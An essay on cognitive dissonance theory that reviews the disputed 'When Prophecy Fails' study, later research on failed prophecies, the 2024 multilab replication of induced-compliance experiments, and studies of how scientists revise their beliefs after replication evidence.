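Kelly thinks that the authors knew their central claims were false. Riecken's note of 18 December supports him on recruiting. The story of a box of Martin's sealed prophecies also supports him. In the book, a believer called Mark would not open the box even to get his own papers out, and the authors offered this as an example of surviving faith. According to the notes, Riecken had put a magical "Seal of Protection" on the box and given the box to one of the observers. The notes contain much less evidence about whether the authors thought the members had lost their faith.

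### Other failed prophecies

Later researchers looked for the same pattern in other groups and mostly did not find it. Robert Balch and two colleagues followed a Baha'i group whose predicted catastrophe did not happen, and found that the failure reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. Joseph Zygmunt reviewed the history of the Jehovah's Witnesses and found that they recruited less after failed predictions. Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy about 1975.

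The study closest to the original gave a mixed result. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described about 135 Pentecostals who went into fallout shelters on 4 July to wait for a nuclear war and stayed for 42 days. Kelly counts it as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. But according to Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), members came out saying that the stay had strengthened their faith. They re-read the recorded prophecies, decided that nobody had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. They did not try to recruit anyone, although the press was watching.

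Melton, a historian of religion, thought this was normal. He rejected the claim about recruiting, and he had noticed forty years before Kelly that Martin's group sought press attention before the date. But he held that groups usually survive a failed prophecy by deciding that the event took place invisibly. William Miller had led tens of thousands of Americans to expect Christ's return in 1844. When it didn't happen, a follower, Hiram Edson, concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a heavenly temple on the appointed day. Edson could then keep Miller's calculation of the date and change only the event, and those who agreed with him became the Seventh-day Adventists. Other followers chose new dates, and fewer people accepted each successive one.

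Scientists do something similar when a prediction fails and they keep the theory but revise an auxiliary assumption. Edson's repair, however, put the event where no one could ever check it, while astronomers could look for Le Verrier's unseen planet.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes that groups normally survive a failed prophecy. Groups that collapse leave few traces, so scholars mostly find those that lasted. Suppose that 100 groups make a failed prediction and 20 survive. If historians find all the survivors but only one in ten of the rest, they will know of 28 groups and conclude that 71% survived. Kelly argues that even among the published cases, the most common outcome was collapse. Of the five groups that he says Melton used as examples of survival, he found that two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members and one was impossible to verify. Groups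 that based their prophecies on the Bible or another widely accepted authority did better than those that relied on a leader's revelations.

Surveys of specialists have the same gap, because scientists who lose faith in a theory tend to leave its field.

### Has Kelly refuted too much?

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He accepts that the infiltration was an ethical problem but does not think the study's flaws much weaken the concept of dissonance. Kelly responds by applying the psychologists' own standard. They counted the Millerites as refuted when Christ did not return, without expecting them to give up Christianity, so in Martin's case only continued belief in the flood prophecy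 or the Christmas message should count.

Kelly's standard is a fair test of the 1956 book, but Gulyas's point is more useful for understanding scientists, because a physicist whose prediction fails can likewise abandon one version of a theory and remain committed to the larger framework. This can be rational. Martin and the Laugheads had believed in contact with aliens before the prophecy, and its failure was weaker evidence against such contact than against the flood. But the failure should have made them at least a little less confident in Martin's messages, and nobody measured whether it did.

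In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to Love's article, the dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory. They point out that Festinger and his colleagues set conditions for conviction to grow after a refutation, and never claimed that it always grows or grows for ever. But Martin and the Laugheads seem to have met the conditions, and the prophecy still lost its defenders within months. A defender of the theory can reply that legal trouble scattered the group, so its members lost the support of fellow believers. The book alone leaves room for doubt about the other members. A writer for Discover thought that Martin was unfazed, but found little evidence in the book that the others believed for more than a few days.

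The Harmon-Joneses also cite a more controlled study, which Daniel Batson published in 1975. Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who accepted the article as true later believed more strongly in his divinity. This is better evidence than the observations of Martin's group. But Batson could not control who believed the article, so those who accepted it may have differed from the others to begin with.

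### What carries over to scientists

Even if the 1956 book were entirely accurate, it would apply poorly to scientists working on hard-to-test theories. Many of them have the conviction, the years of commitment and the supportive colleagues, but their theories have not been clearly refuted. Martin's flood was predicted for a specific date, and everyone could see the next morning that it had not come. A theory whose particles might always be a little too heavy to detect does not meet the third and fourth conditions, so Festinger's account gives no reason to expect a surge of conviction after a null result.

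The case is more instructive about the three scientists who wrote the book. They had a theory before they had the evidence, went to great trouble to test it, and judged similar visits to Martin's house differently depending on the date. Their book is a good example of motivated reasoning if they did so sincerely. But Kelly believes they knew that the claims were false, in which case they were misleading their readers and may have been no more certain than the evidence allowed. Kelly found no record of whether any of the three still believed the theory after the group fell apart.

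## The induced-compliance experiments and their replication

Psychologists' main evidence for dissonance comes from laboratory experiments. The most common method is induced compliance, in which experimenters lead people to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. In 2024, researchers from 39 laboratories published the largest test of this method so far, and the results did not support the central prediction.

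### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, reported the experiment that made the method famous. Stanford students spent an hour on deliberately dull work, putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then turning pegs on a board a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. He paid some of these students $1 for the lie and others $20, which is more than $200 in today's money. A comparison group did the same work but was not asked to lie.

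Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the work had been, from −5 to +5. Those who had not lied gave it an average rating of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 averaged slightly below zero, and those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35. Psychologists who thought that larger rewards change attitudes more would have expected the opposite. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie and $1 is not, so the badly paid students eased the conflict by deciding that the work had not been so bad.

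Each of the three groups had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith had also excluded 11 of their 71 participants, including some who saw through the story, told the next person the truth or refused the money.

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem offered an explanation that didn't involve discomfort. He argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they do and under what pressure. An outsider who hears a man praise a task for $20 assumes that he did it for the money, but if the man was paid $1, the outsider assumes that he more or less meant it. Bem played other students a recording about such a man and asked them to guess how he felt about the task. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the ratings in the original experiment.

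Bem's idea gives a much milder account of scientists' certainty than Festinger's does. A theorist who has defended a theory in print for decades, with no obvious pressure to do so, might conclude that they must be convinced of it, even if nothing threatened their self-image.

Psychologists spent years trying to decide between the two theories by experiment, but supporters of each could usually account for the other side's results. The most telling experiments tested for the discomfort itself. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own view, and told some that it would make them tense. Those students could blame the pill for any unease, and they did not change their attitudes. This result is hard to explain if people merely infer their attitudes from their behaviour, but the experiment had only ten people in each group.

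### From payment to choice

By the late 1960s, most experimenters varied how free students felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write a short essay in favour of a policy they opposed, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply telling the others to write. Dissonance theorists expected the students who had been reminded to move further toward the position they had argued, because they could not blame the experimenter for the essay.

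Kunda's 1990 review reported the effect of free choice on attitude change as an established finding. Aronson's version of dissonance theory depends on this effect, and so does the claim about scientists, which starts with their free choice of career.

Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a typical experiment of this kind in 1983. They recruited 30 students who had said, one to three weeks earlier, that they were against banning alcohol on campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, ten were told to write in favour of it, and ten freely wrote against it. The first group's attitudes changed more than those of the other two. The effect size, d, was 2.40, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of that size would put the average student in the first group further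 toward the ban than about 99% of the students in the others. The typical d in social psychology is about 0.4.

### The replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment with changes meant to make it a better test. The journal approved the design and main analyses before any data came in. Laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. After exclusions, mostly of people who had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the university the next year, 3,822 remained for the main comparison.

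Most students heard that their university was considering raising tuition fees substantially. Where a fee increase made no sense, the laboratories used another unpopular idea, such as harder exams in Bergen and 6 a.m. classes in Tehran. The students had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs, supposedly for the committee that would decide.

One group wrote in favour of the increase after the experimenter told them it was "completely up to you" and they signed a form saying they understood this. The experimenter told a second group to write in favour of it. The third group, also free to refuse, wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for the committee to look into. Among the students with a free choice, the experimenters did not know who was writing for the increase and who was writing the neutral essay, so they could not influence one group more than the other. In nearly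 all the laboratories, the students had given their opinion in a survey at least a week earlier.

| | Free to refuse, wrote for the policy | Told to write for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote a neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
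| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The students who received the reminder felt much freer, but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The effect of choice on support for the policy was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. If free choice did increase support in this experiment, the effect was probably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, or about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale.

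Students who freely wrote in favour of the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, but the effect was small (d = 0.26). Comparing their attitudes with their earlier answers gave about the same result. The students who wrote for the policy moved by a full point, but the neutral group moved by half a point, so only the other half-point can be due to arguing for the policy. At 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 9, the average student was still firmly against it.

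Vaidis and colleagues also examined an old complaint that experimenters discard participants who refuse to write what they are told. People with the strongest views are the most likely to refuse, and they refuse more often when they have a free choice. Suppose ten students have a free choice, and two rate a policy 1 while eight rate it 3, for an average of 2.6. If the two refuse and the experimenter drops them, the average rises to 3.0, although nobody has changed their mind. In the replication, 11% of students with a free choice broke the rules of the essay, compared with 6% of those without one. The main analysis included these students and a second excluded them, as earlier researchers had done, but choice made no difference in either.

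### What could have moved the students

The result counts against the versions of dissonance theory that require people to feel responsible for what they did, including Aronson's. Less obviously, it also counts against Bem's explanation. On his account, people should learn less about their attitudes from an essay they had to write than from one they chose to write, just as they learn less from a lie that paid $20. If choice does not matter, one of the main patterns self-perception was meant to explain does not exist. Vaidis and colleagues reject Bem's explanation for another reason. Students who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group, and inferring an attitude would not require that discomfort or conflict.

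One of the two remaining explanations is the simplest form of dissonance theory, in which inconsistency causes discomfort whether or not a person had a choice. Festinger stated the theory this way in 1957, and some researchers have returned to that version. In Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Levy's *An Action-Based Model of Cognitive-Dissonance Processes*, people feel dissonance when thoughts that would lead them to act in different ways conflict and make it hard to act. Sleegers, one of the lead authors of the replication, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.

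The second is self-persuasion. People who have to think of arguments for a view may find some of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith began their paper with two studies by Janis and King, who had found that people who improvised a speech against their own opinion moved toward the speech's position more than people who only listened to it. This could happen without discomfort, and there is no reason it should depend on having a choice.

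The students' reports of their feelings give mixed evidence for deciding between the two. Writing for the policy made students feel more conflicted than writing the neutral essay did, with a d of about 0.6, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who wrote for the policy by choice, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to it afterwards, whereas they should have changed their attitudes more if discomfort had caused the change. Dissonance theorists can reply that the students reported their feelings only after changing their attitudes, so those who had come to favour the policy already felt better. It is also likely that the students who hated the policy most found the essay most unpleasant and were hardest to persuade.

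Self-persuasion is the simpler explanation of the attitude change, since it accounts for the essay's effect, the irrelevance of choice and the lack of any benefit from discomfort. But the replication was not designed to test it. To do that, researchers could ask people with no opinion on a policy to list arguments for it. These people would have no prior opinion to contradict, so any shift would have to come from the arguments.

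### The dispute over the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who had defended the theory against Love's article, also objected to the replication. They mainly argued that the students who were told to write did not feel forced. These students rated their freedom at 4.44, near the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If that was enough freedom to produce dissonance, both groups would have felt it and changed their attitudes. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the students had blamed their unease on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start had made the issue seem less important.

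Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling instead of by assigned group. Students who wrote for the policy moved toward it only if they reported a high degree of choice. This seems to support the theory, but the analysis loses the advantage of random assignment. Strong opposition to higher fees could make a student both feel pushed into writing the essay and resist changing their mind. The students also rated their freedom after stating their attitude, so those who had moved toward the policy may have remembered the essay as more voluntary than it was.

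The replicators answered both commentaries. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found nine earlier studies in which students without a choice had felt even freer than those in the replication, and the original researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. Psychologists also disagree about whether attitude change should grow steadily with perceived choice or appear only above some threshold. If it grows steadily, a two-point gap in perceived choice should have produced at least a small gap in attitudes. If students had blamed the pandemic for their discomfort, writing the essay should not have changed their attitudes either, but it did. And if a short task beforehand can remove the effect, Sleegers and colleagues ask when it would ever appear in real life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something.

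They then examined about a hundred earlier essay experiments that varied how much choice participants had. The median was 13.5 people per group, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology. With 14 per group, the chance is about one in five, and a simple comparison reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is at least 0.78. A meta-analysis had put the average effect of induced compliance at 0.81. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies could produce such an average even if the true effect were much smaller.

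The Harmon-Joneses and three colleagues continued the argument in 2025 with a paper whose title states that valid replications require valid methods. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?* replied that the original studies should meet the same standard, and that journals report far more successes than such small studies could yield. The replication's critics have one good procedural point, made in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, which is that nobody seems to have tried out the full procedure before 39 laboratories used it. Vaidis and colleagues had tested the essay topics in advance, but they mention no trial run of the whole experiment.

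A defender of the choice effect could reasonably stay fairly confident after the null result, though less confident than before. Suppose the defender's credence in the effect was 0.90 before the study, with a 20% chance that a flaw in the procedure would hide it. If the effect was real and the procedure sound, a study of this size would still miss it about 5% of the time. The probability of a null result is then 0.24 if the effect is real and close to 1 if it is not, so the credence should fall to about 0.68. It could stay near 0.90 only if the defender had been almost sure in advance that the procedure would fail.

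Sleegers and colleagues suspect that some of the objections to the replication came from attachment to the old result, and ask whether anyone would have mentioned the pandemic or the length of the essays if the replication had succeeded. Probably no one would have, but people with no stake in the theory might also have looked for flaws in the failed replication after reading a hundred studies that supported the theory.

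Some researchers in the dispute went against their own earlier work. Marie-Amélie Martinie co-wrote the criticism by Sleegers and colleagues, which covers four induced-compliance studies she published between 2006 and 2017, all with fewer than 20 people per group. Several laboratories in the replication had found the effect before, and their members co-wrote a paper that expresses "serious doubts about previous findings". Researchers who join a replication are probably more open to an unfavourable result than those who stay away, so these cases do not show how dissonance researchers in general reacted. But they do show that scientists can give up a finding they built part of their career on, at least when a test is large and its terms are fixed in advance.

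A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, cites studies of military conscription in democracies and dictatorships, in which people forced to serve did not come to justify their service as induced compliance would predict. If dissonance requires a free choice, conscripts should feel little of it, because they can blame the state. But if inconsistency is enough, as the replication might suggest, conscripts who disliked the army should have come to like it more. The evidence therefore counts mainly against the second version of the theory, which did best in the replication, although many conscripts may not have objected to serving in the first place.

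### Choosing and suffering

In 1956 Jack Brehm studied dissonance without asking anyone to argue for a position. He had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower, most clearly when they had liked both about equally. Brehm concluded that they were easing the discomfort of having given up something good.

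In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about preferences that the first ratings missed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for an iron, but she carelessly rates both 5 at first. She then chooses the toaster. If her second ratings are accurate, they are 6 and 4, and her preference seems to have changed after the choice, although it was the same all along.

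One remedy is to add a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any gap that appears in that group, so researchers can subtract it. Another is to make the choice uninformative. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations supposedly flashed too fast to see, when the screen actually showed nonsense. People later rated the destinations they had "chosen" higher, but not when a computer had made the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the problem and found an average effect of d = 0.40, so choosing something does seem to make people like it moderately more. This is better evidence for dissonance than the essay experiments now provide, and here the person's own choice does matter.

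Chen and Risen's argument applies directly to scientists and raises the self-selection problem again, this time within a single person. A physicist who had to choose between two research fields and now strongly prefers the one they chose may have slightly preferred it from the beginning.

The other method is effort justification, which Aronson used when he made people go through an embarrassing procedure to join a boring group. Thomas Zentall, who studies learning in animals, has argued that such results could have a simpler explanation, which is that anything looks better by contrast after a hard stretch. Pigeons that have to peck many times before one colour appears and only once before another come to prefer the first colour, even though the same food follows both. Harmon-Jones (2017), in *Clarifying concepts in cognitive dissonance theory*, defends the dissonance explanation for animals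 as well as people, but only by using a very broad definition of a cognition. By Zentall's account, a proof that took three years would please its author more than one that took a week, even without self-justification.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker still. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that American college fraternities with harsh initiations do not have greater solidarity than others. Because students join voluntarily, fraternities are closer to Aronson's experiment than conscription is. But fraternities may differ in many other ways, and solidarity within a group is not quite the same as how much a new member values having joined.

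Dissonance researchers are also moving on to other methods. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, recommends studying people who care about animals but eat meat, an area where a registered replication has succeeded. It also recommends studies of "induced hypocrisy", in which people publicly recommend something and then have to recall their own failures to do it.

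### Five minutes and thirty years

A theorist who defends a theory for thirty years usually believes in it, so they are rarely arguing against their own view, as the students were. They are more like the ten students in Croyle and Cooper's experiment who wrote against an alcohol ban that they already opposed. Vaidis and colleagues left this group out because writing in support of one's own view may strengthen it, and they wanted a comparison group whose views would not change. That possibility may be the most important one for scientists. If people become surer of a view each time they argue for it, a theorist could become overconfident through ordinary work, without any failed prediction or threat to their self-image.

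The essay experiments are closer to the case of a theorist who has begun to have doubts but still writes a confident grant proposal. Both surviving explanations predict that writing the proposal will push the theorist's private belief back toward the theory, even if the funding system largely required the confident tone. This makes it harder to detect the effect of incentives by comparing private with public confidence. If people who exaggerate gradually convince themselves, their private confidence will come to match their public confidence, and an anonymous survey late in their careers could not show that incentives had started the process.

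The experiments do not show how large such an effect would be in scientists. The students' attitudes moved by half a point after five minutes of writing, and the researchers measured them immediately. If the shift fades within a day, thirty years of advocacy would have little effect, but if it accumulates, the effect could be very large. The students were also giving an opinion on what their university should do, while a physicist's belief concerns a fact that colleagues can argue about. Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking scientists privately how likely they think their theory is to be true, before and several months after they write a grant proposal, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who hold the same view but are not applying that year.

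## How researchers judge evidence against their own views

The students in the essay experiments had no professional stake in tuition fees. To study people with such a stake in the question, psychologists have sent working scientists reports that differ only in their results and asked how good the research is. Scientists usually rate a report higher when its results agree with their views. It is harder to tell whether they do this to protect themselves, and whether it stops them from changing their minds.

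### Referees and a misprint

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney described what he believed was the first controlled experiment on refereeing. He asked 75 guest reviewers to referee a short paper he had made up. Their journal promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for schoolwork. The paper was about whether rewards backfire. Critics had recently argued that children lose interest in an activity once the prizes stop, which behaviourists had energetically denied.

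In the invented study, preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and the experimenters later checked whether the children still played with puzzles without prizes. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested in puzzles than children who had only had access to them, and in another they became less interested. A third version stopped after the methods. The last two had ambiguous results, and their discussions took opposite sides. Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

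| Average rating | Result favours rewards | Result against rewards | No results | Ambiguous, discussion favours rewards | Ambiguous, discussion against rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Mahoney's referees thought much less of the same methods when the result went against behaviourism. A misprint in the methods section said that eight children were divided into three equal groups, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees who read the unwelcome result pointed this out, compared with only three of the 12 who read the welcome one.

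This fits Kunda's account, in which people search harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike. But the flaw was real, so the referees who liked the conclusion did the poorer job. Authors may check their own work in the same way. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors' hypotheses. If authors recheck only disappointing results, most of the errors that remain will favour their hypotheses.

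Mahoney inferred the referees' views from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. He also had no group of referees who opposed behaviourism, so he could not show that they would have preferred the other version. Some of the preference might have nothing to do with theory. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 referees for two orthopaedic journals read a paper that reported either a benefit or no difference. The referees found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower. However, Elson and colleagues found only a small preference for the significant result when they sent a dummy abstract to 127 reviewers for a 2015 conference, according to Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*.

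A preference for positive findings does not explain Mahoney's main result very well, because the version the referees disliked also reported a clear effect of rewards, but in the direction they did not favour. Loyalty to behaviourism does not explain everything either, because the referees were hardest on the ambiguous paper whose discussion supported behaviourism. They also agreed with each other far less than they had expected when rating the methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they had expected about 0.7, but the actual figure was 0.03.

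### Parapsychologists and their critics

In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published a study with the comparison that Mahoney's lacked, using a dispute with committed people on both sides. Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that Koehler took addresses from organisations on each side and sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics descriptions of an invented ganzfeld experiment. In this kind of telepathy test, one person concentrates on a picture and another, cut off from ordinary sights and sounds, tries to describe it. Koehler varied the quality of the experiment and whether it found telepathy. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied.

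Both groups rated experiments more highly when the results agreed with their views. This bias was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). If identity investment caused the bias, one might expect more of it in career telepathy researchers, although people who join a sceptics' organisation may also care a great deal about being right.

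A perfectly rational sceptic could show the larger bias too. Suppose a sceptic gives telepathy a credence of 0.01 and a parapsychologist gives it 0.90, and both are 80% sure that an experiment is sound. A sound experiment finds telepathy 80% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it does not. A flawed one finds it half the time either way. Once they know the result, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the experiment was sound:

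| | It found telepathy | It found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Parapsychologist | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Both now trust the experiment more when it agrees with them than when it disagrees, and the difference is over three times as large for the sceptic, whose starting credence was more extreme.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, accepts that people may reasonably start from different priors, but he argues that this cannot justify disagreement about how strong a given piece of evidence is. His objection holds for features described in Koehler's reports, such as the method of randomisation and the use of blind judges, but not for flaws that a report might leave out, which a reader who finds the result hard to believe has good reason to suspect.

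The identity explanation fits Koehler's other experiment less well. He gave 297 advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies. MacCoun reports that the students rated studies more favourably when they agreed with the belief they had been given, especially when that belief was strong. The students' self-image could hardly have depended on issues invented for the experiment, so confirmation bias alone can produce the pattern.

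Scientists' wishes may bias how they judge evidence, in addition to the effect of their prior beliefs. *Of preferences and priors* reports experiments in which 4,010 participants rated a politically relevant study, some before they knew its result and others afterwards. What people wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently biased the later ratings. The participants were political partisans, though, and scientists judging their own field may behave differently.

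One survey of scientists also suggests that expectations influence them less as they gain experience. In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, 623 biologists interpreted ambiguous scatterplots that differed only in their labels. Many saw a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, but the most experienced biologists did this least. This is some evidence against the idea that attachment to a view always grows over a career and distorts how scientists read data, though the graphs did not test the biologists' own theories.

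All these experiments used made-up material, and a low rating for a report does not show how much the reader's belief has changed. The lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* criticizes studies of confirmation bias for often being artificial and seldom justifying their standard of good reasoning. Its cautionary example is Robert Rosenthal's famous work on how experimenters' expectations affect their results. Later critics found much smaller effects, but scientists still cite Rosenthal more than the critique.

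### Beliefs before and after replication

In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, Alexander McDiarmid (2021) measured psychologists' beliefs about 35 social psychology studies that large groups of laboratories were about to repeat. The participants ranged from graduate students to professors. Each read summaries of three studies and estimated the size of each true effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, defined as a d above 0.1. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. The second round covered only about 25 of the studies because some replications had not yet appeared. McDiarmid analysed the answers of 1,096 people.

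He needed a standard for how far each person should have moved. He treated a person's two answers as a bell curve, centred on their estimate of the effect and just wide enough to match the probability they had given. The replication supplied a second bell curve, centred on the effect it had found, with the standard error as its width. If the two curves have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Bayes' rule combines them into a third with

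mean = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

When a prior belief is combined with new evidence, the narrower curve counts for more. In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist estimates an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of 0.145. The replication finds 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The combined curve has a mean of about 0.07 and 27% of it lies above 0.1, so the psychologist's confidence should fall to 27%. By this standard, someone who starts with a firm belief should move less, because their curve is narrow.

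| Average confidence that the effect is more than trivial | Replication should lower confidence | Replication should raise confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| After the replication | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian standard | 5% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their minds a good deal, but less than this standard required. They made about three-fifths of the required change when the evidence went against the original finding and two-fifths when it supported it. If they had been protecting published findings, we would expect them to have changed their minds less when the evidence was unfavorable. Changing too little in both directions looks more like the caution of Edwards's subjects in the poker chip experiments.

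The standard may also be too strict, because it assumes that each replication was a fair test of the original finding. Suppose someone starts at 63% and thinks there is a 40% chance that the replication was unfair and therefore uninformative. Their confidence should then be about 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 63%, or 28%, which is where the psychologists ended up.

McDiarmid anticipated that doubts about the replications might explain the shortfall, and looked separately at people who gave the replication the highest mark for quality and saw only minor differences from the original. When their confidence should have fallen, it ended at 17%, against a standard of 4%. Doubts about the replications therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. McDiarmid also calculated that the shortfall would disappear only if people's initial beliefs had been about 2.75 times as precise as assumed.

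In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave psychology researchers sets of four experiments on the same theory. Only about 2% reasoned as Bayes' rule requires, and many simply counted how many results were statistically significant. Those who did not follow Bayes' rule would fall short of McDiarmid's standard even if they had no preferred answer.

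Psychologists may do worse in ordinary life, because many participants probably guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and may have tried to look open to it.

### What McDiarmid counted as investment

McDiarmid expected people with more invested in a finding to give it up less readily, as the motivated-reasoning account of scientists predicts, but he initially found the opposite. When a replication should have lowered confidence, people more invested in the original finding lowered theirs more, by about 8 additional points for each step on a five-point scale of investment. They had probably started out more confident and so had more room to lower it.

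McDiarmid then compared people who had started with the same confidence. Among them, each extra step of investment went with a final confidence about 2 points higher (p = 0.043). A person with a strong preference for the finding would end up about 4 points above a person with no preference, whereas the average shortfall from the Bayesian standard was 23 points. McDiarmid had not planned this analysis, and an effect this small could easily be due to chance. He concluded that invested people were not more resistant to changing their minds, even after he allowed for their starting beliefs. That is slightly too strong, but investment clearly explains little of the shortfall.

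This comes close to the test that Kunda's caffeine experiment suggested, which was to compare people who share an opinion but differ in what they want to be true. It is the best evidence so far that wanting a finding to be true does little to keep psychologists believing it.

But McDiarmid measured investment with one question. He asked people how invested they were in the finding, on a scale from a strong preference that later research refute it to a strong preference that later research support it. This measures what people wanted, and they could want a finding to hold up because they taught it to students or found it charming, without having worked on it. One of the studies tested whether Americans, unlike people in Hong Kong, expect a rich person to live further north on the map of an invented city, and probably few psychologists had built their self-image on that finding.

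McDiarmid also did not separately analyse researchers' judgements of their own findings, and there were probably few of these, since each person read only three of the 35 studies. His result is therefore strong evidence about ordinary preferences but very weak evidence about cases where researchers have their identity invested in a view. MacCoun suggested in 1998 that motives might matter most when researchers have to reconsider a position they have publicly endorsed, and hardly anyone in this study had to do that.

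McDiarmid also looked for the behaviour that Mahoney had seen in referees. Half the participants rated the replication's methods before learning the result and again afterwards. If they were defending their beliefs, those most confident in the original finding should have rated the methods lower after an unwelcome result, but there was hardly any sign of this. These psychologists also changed their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted in the first round, when they considered hypothetical results.

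Psychologists who thought they knew more than their colleagues about confirmation bias and motivated reasoning were no better at updating their beliefs in response to new evidence. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility moved their beliefs slightly further in the direction the evidence supported.

### Scientists who collected the data themselves

Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs*, studied researchers who were helping to run one or more of six replication projects, each spread over many laboratories. The researchers reported their belief in the original effect, and their estimate of its size, before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing everyone's. A later summary, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs*, reports that 214 scientists changed their beliefs too much, the reverse of McDiarmid's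 finding. Their belief in an effect fell sharply when a result was not statistically significant, and the size of the effect they had observed made little difference.

A null result from one laboratory should lower a researcher's confidence much less. If the true effect is d = 0.3, a laboratory that tests 80 people, half of them in each group, will miss it about 73% of the time. If there is no effect, the laboratory will get a null result 95% of the time. A researcher with a credence of 0.60 that the effect exists should therefore lower it only to about 0.54.

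The two studies may disagree because McDiarmid's participants read summaries, while Protzko and Simons's ran the replications themselves. Aronson's experiments on effort suggest that someone who has spent months collecting data would be motivated to think the data matter. If so, the scientists were still justifying their past work, but that work was the replication, so their effort pushed them away from the original theory. There are simpler explanations. One is that people who take "not significant" to mean "no effect" will overreact to any null result, whoever produced it. Scientists who volunteer for replications may also doubt the original effects more than their colleagues do, and so need less evidence to drop them.

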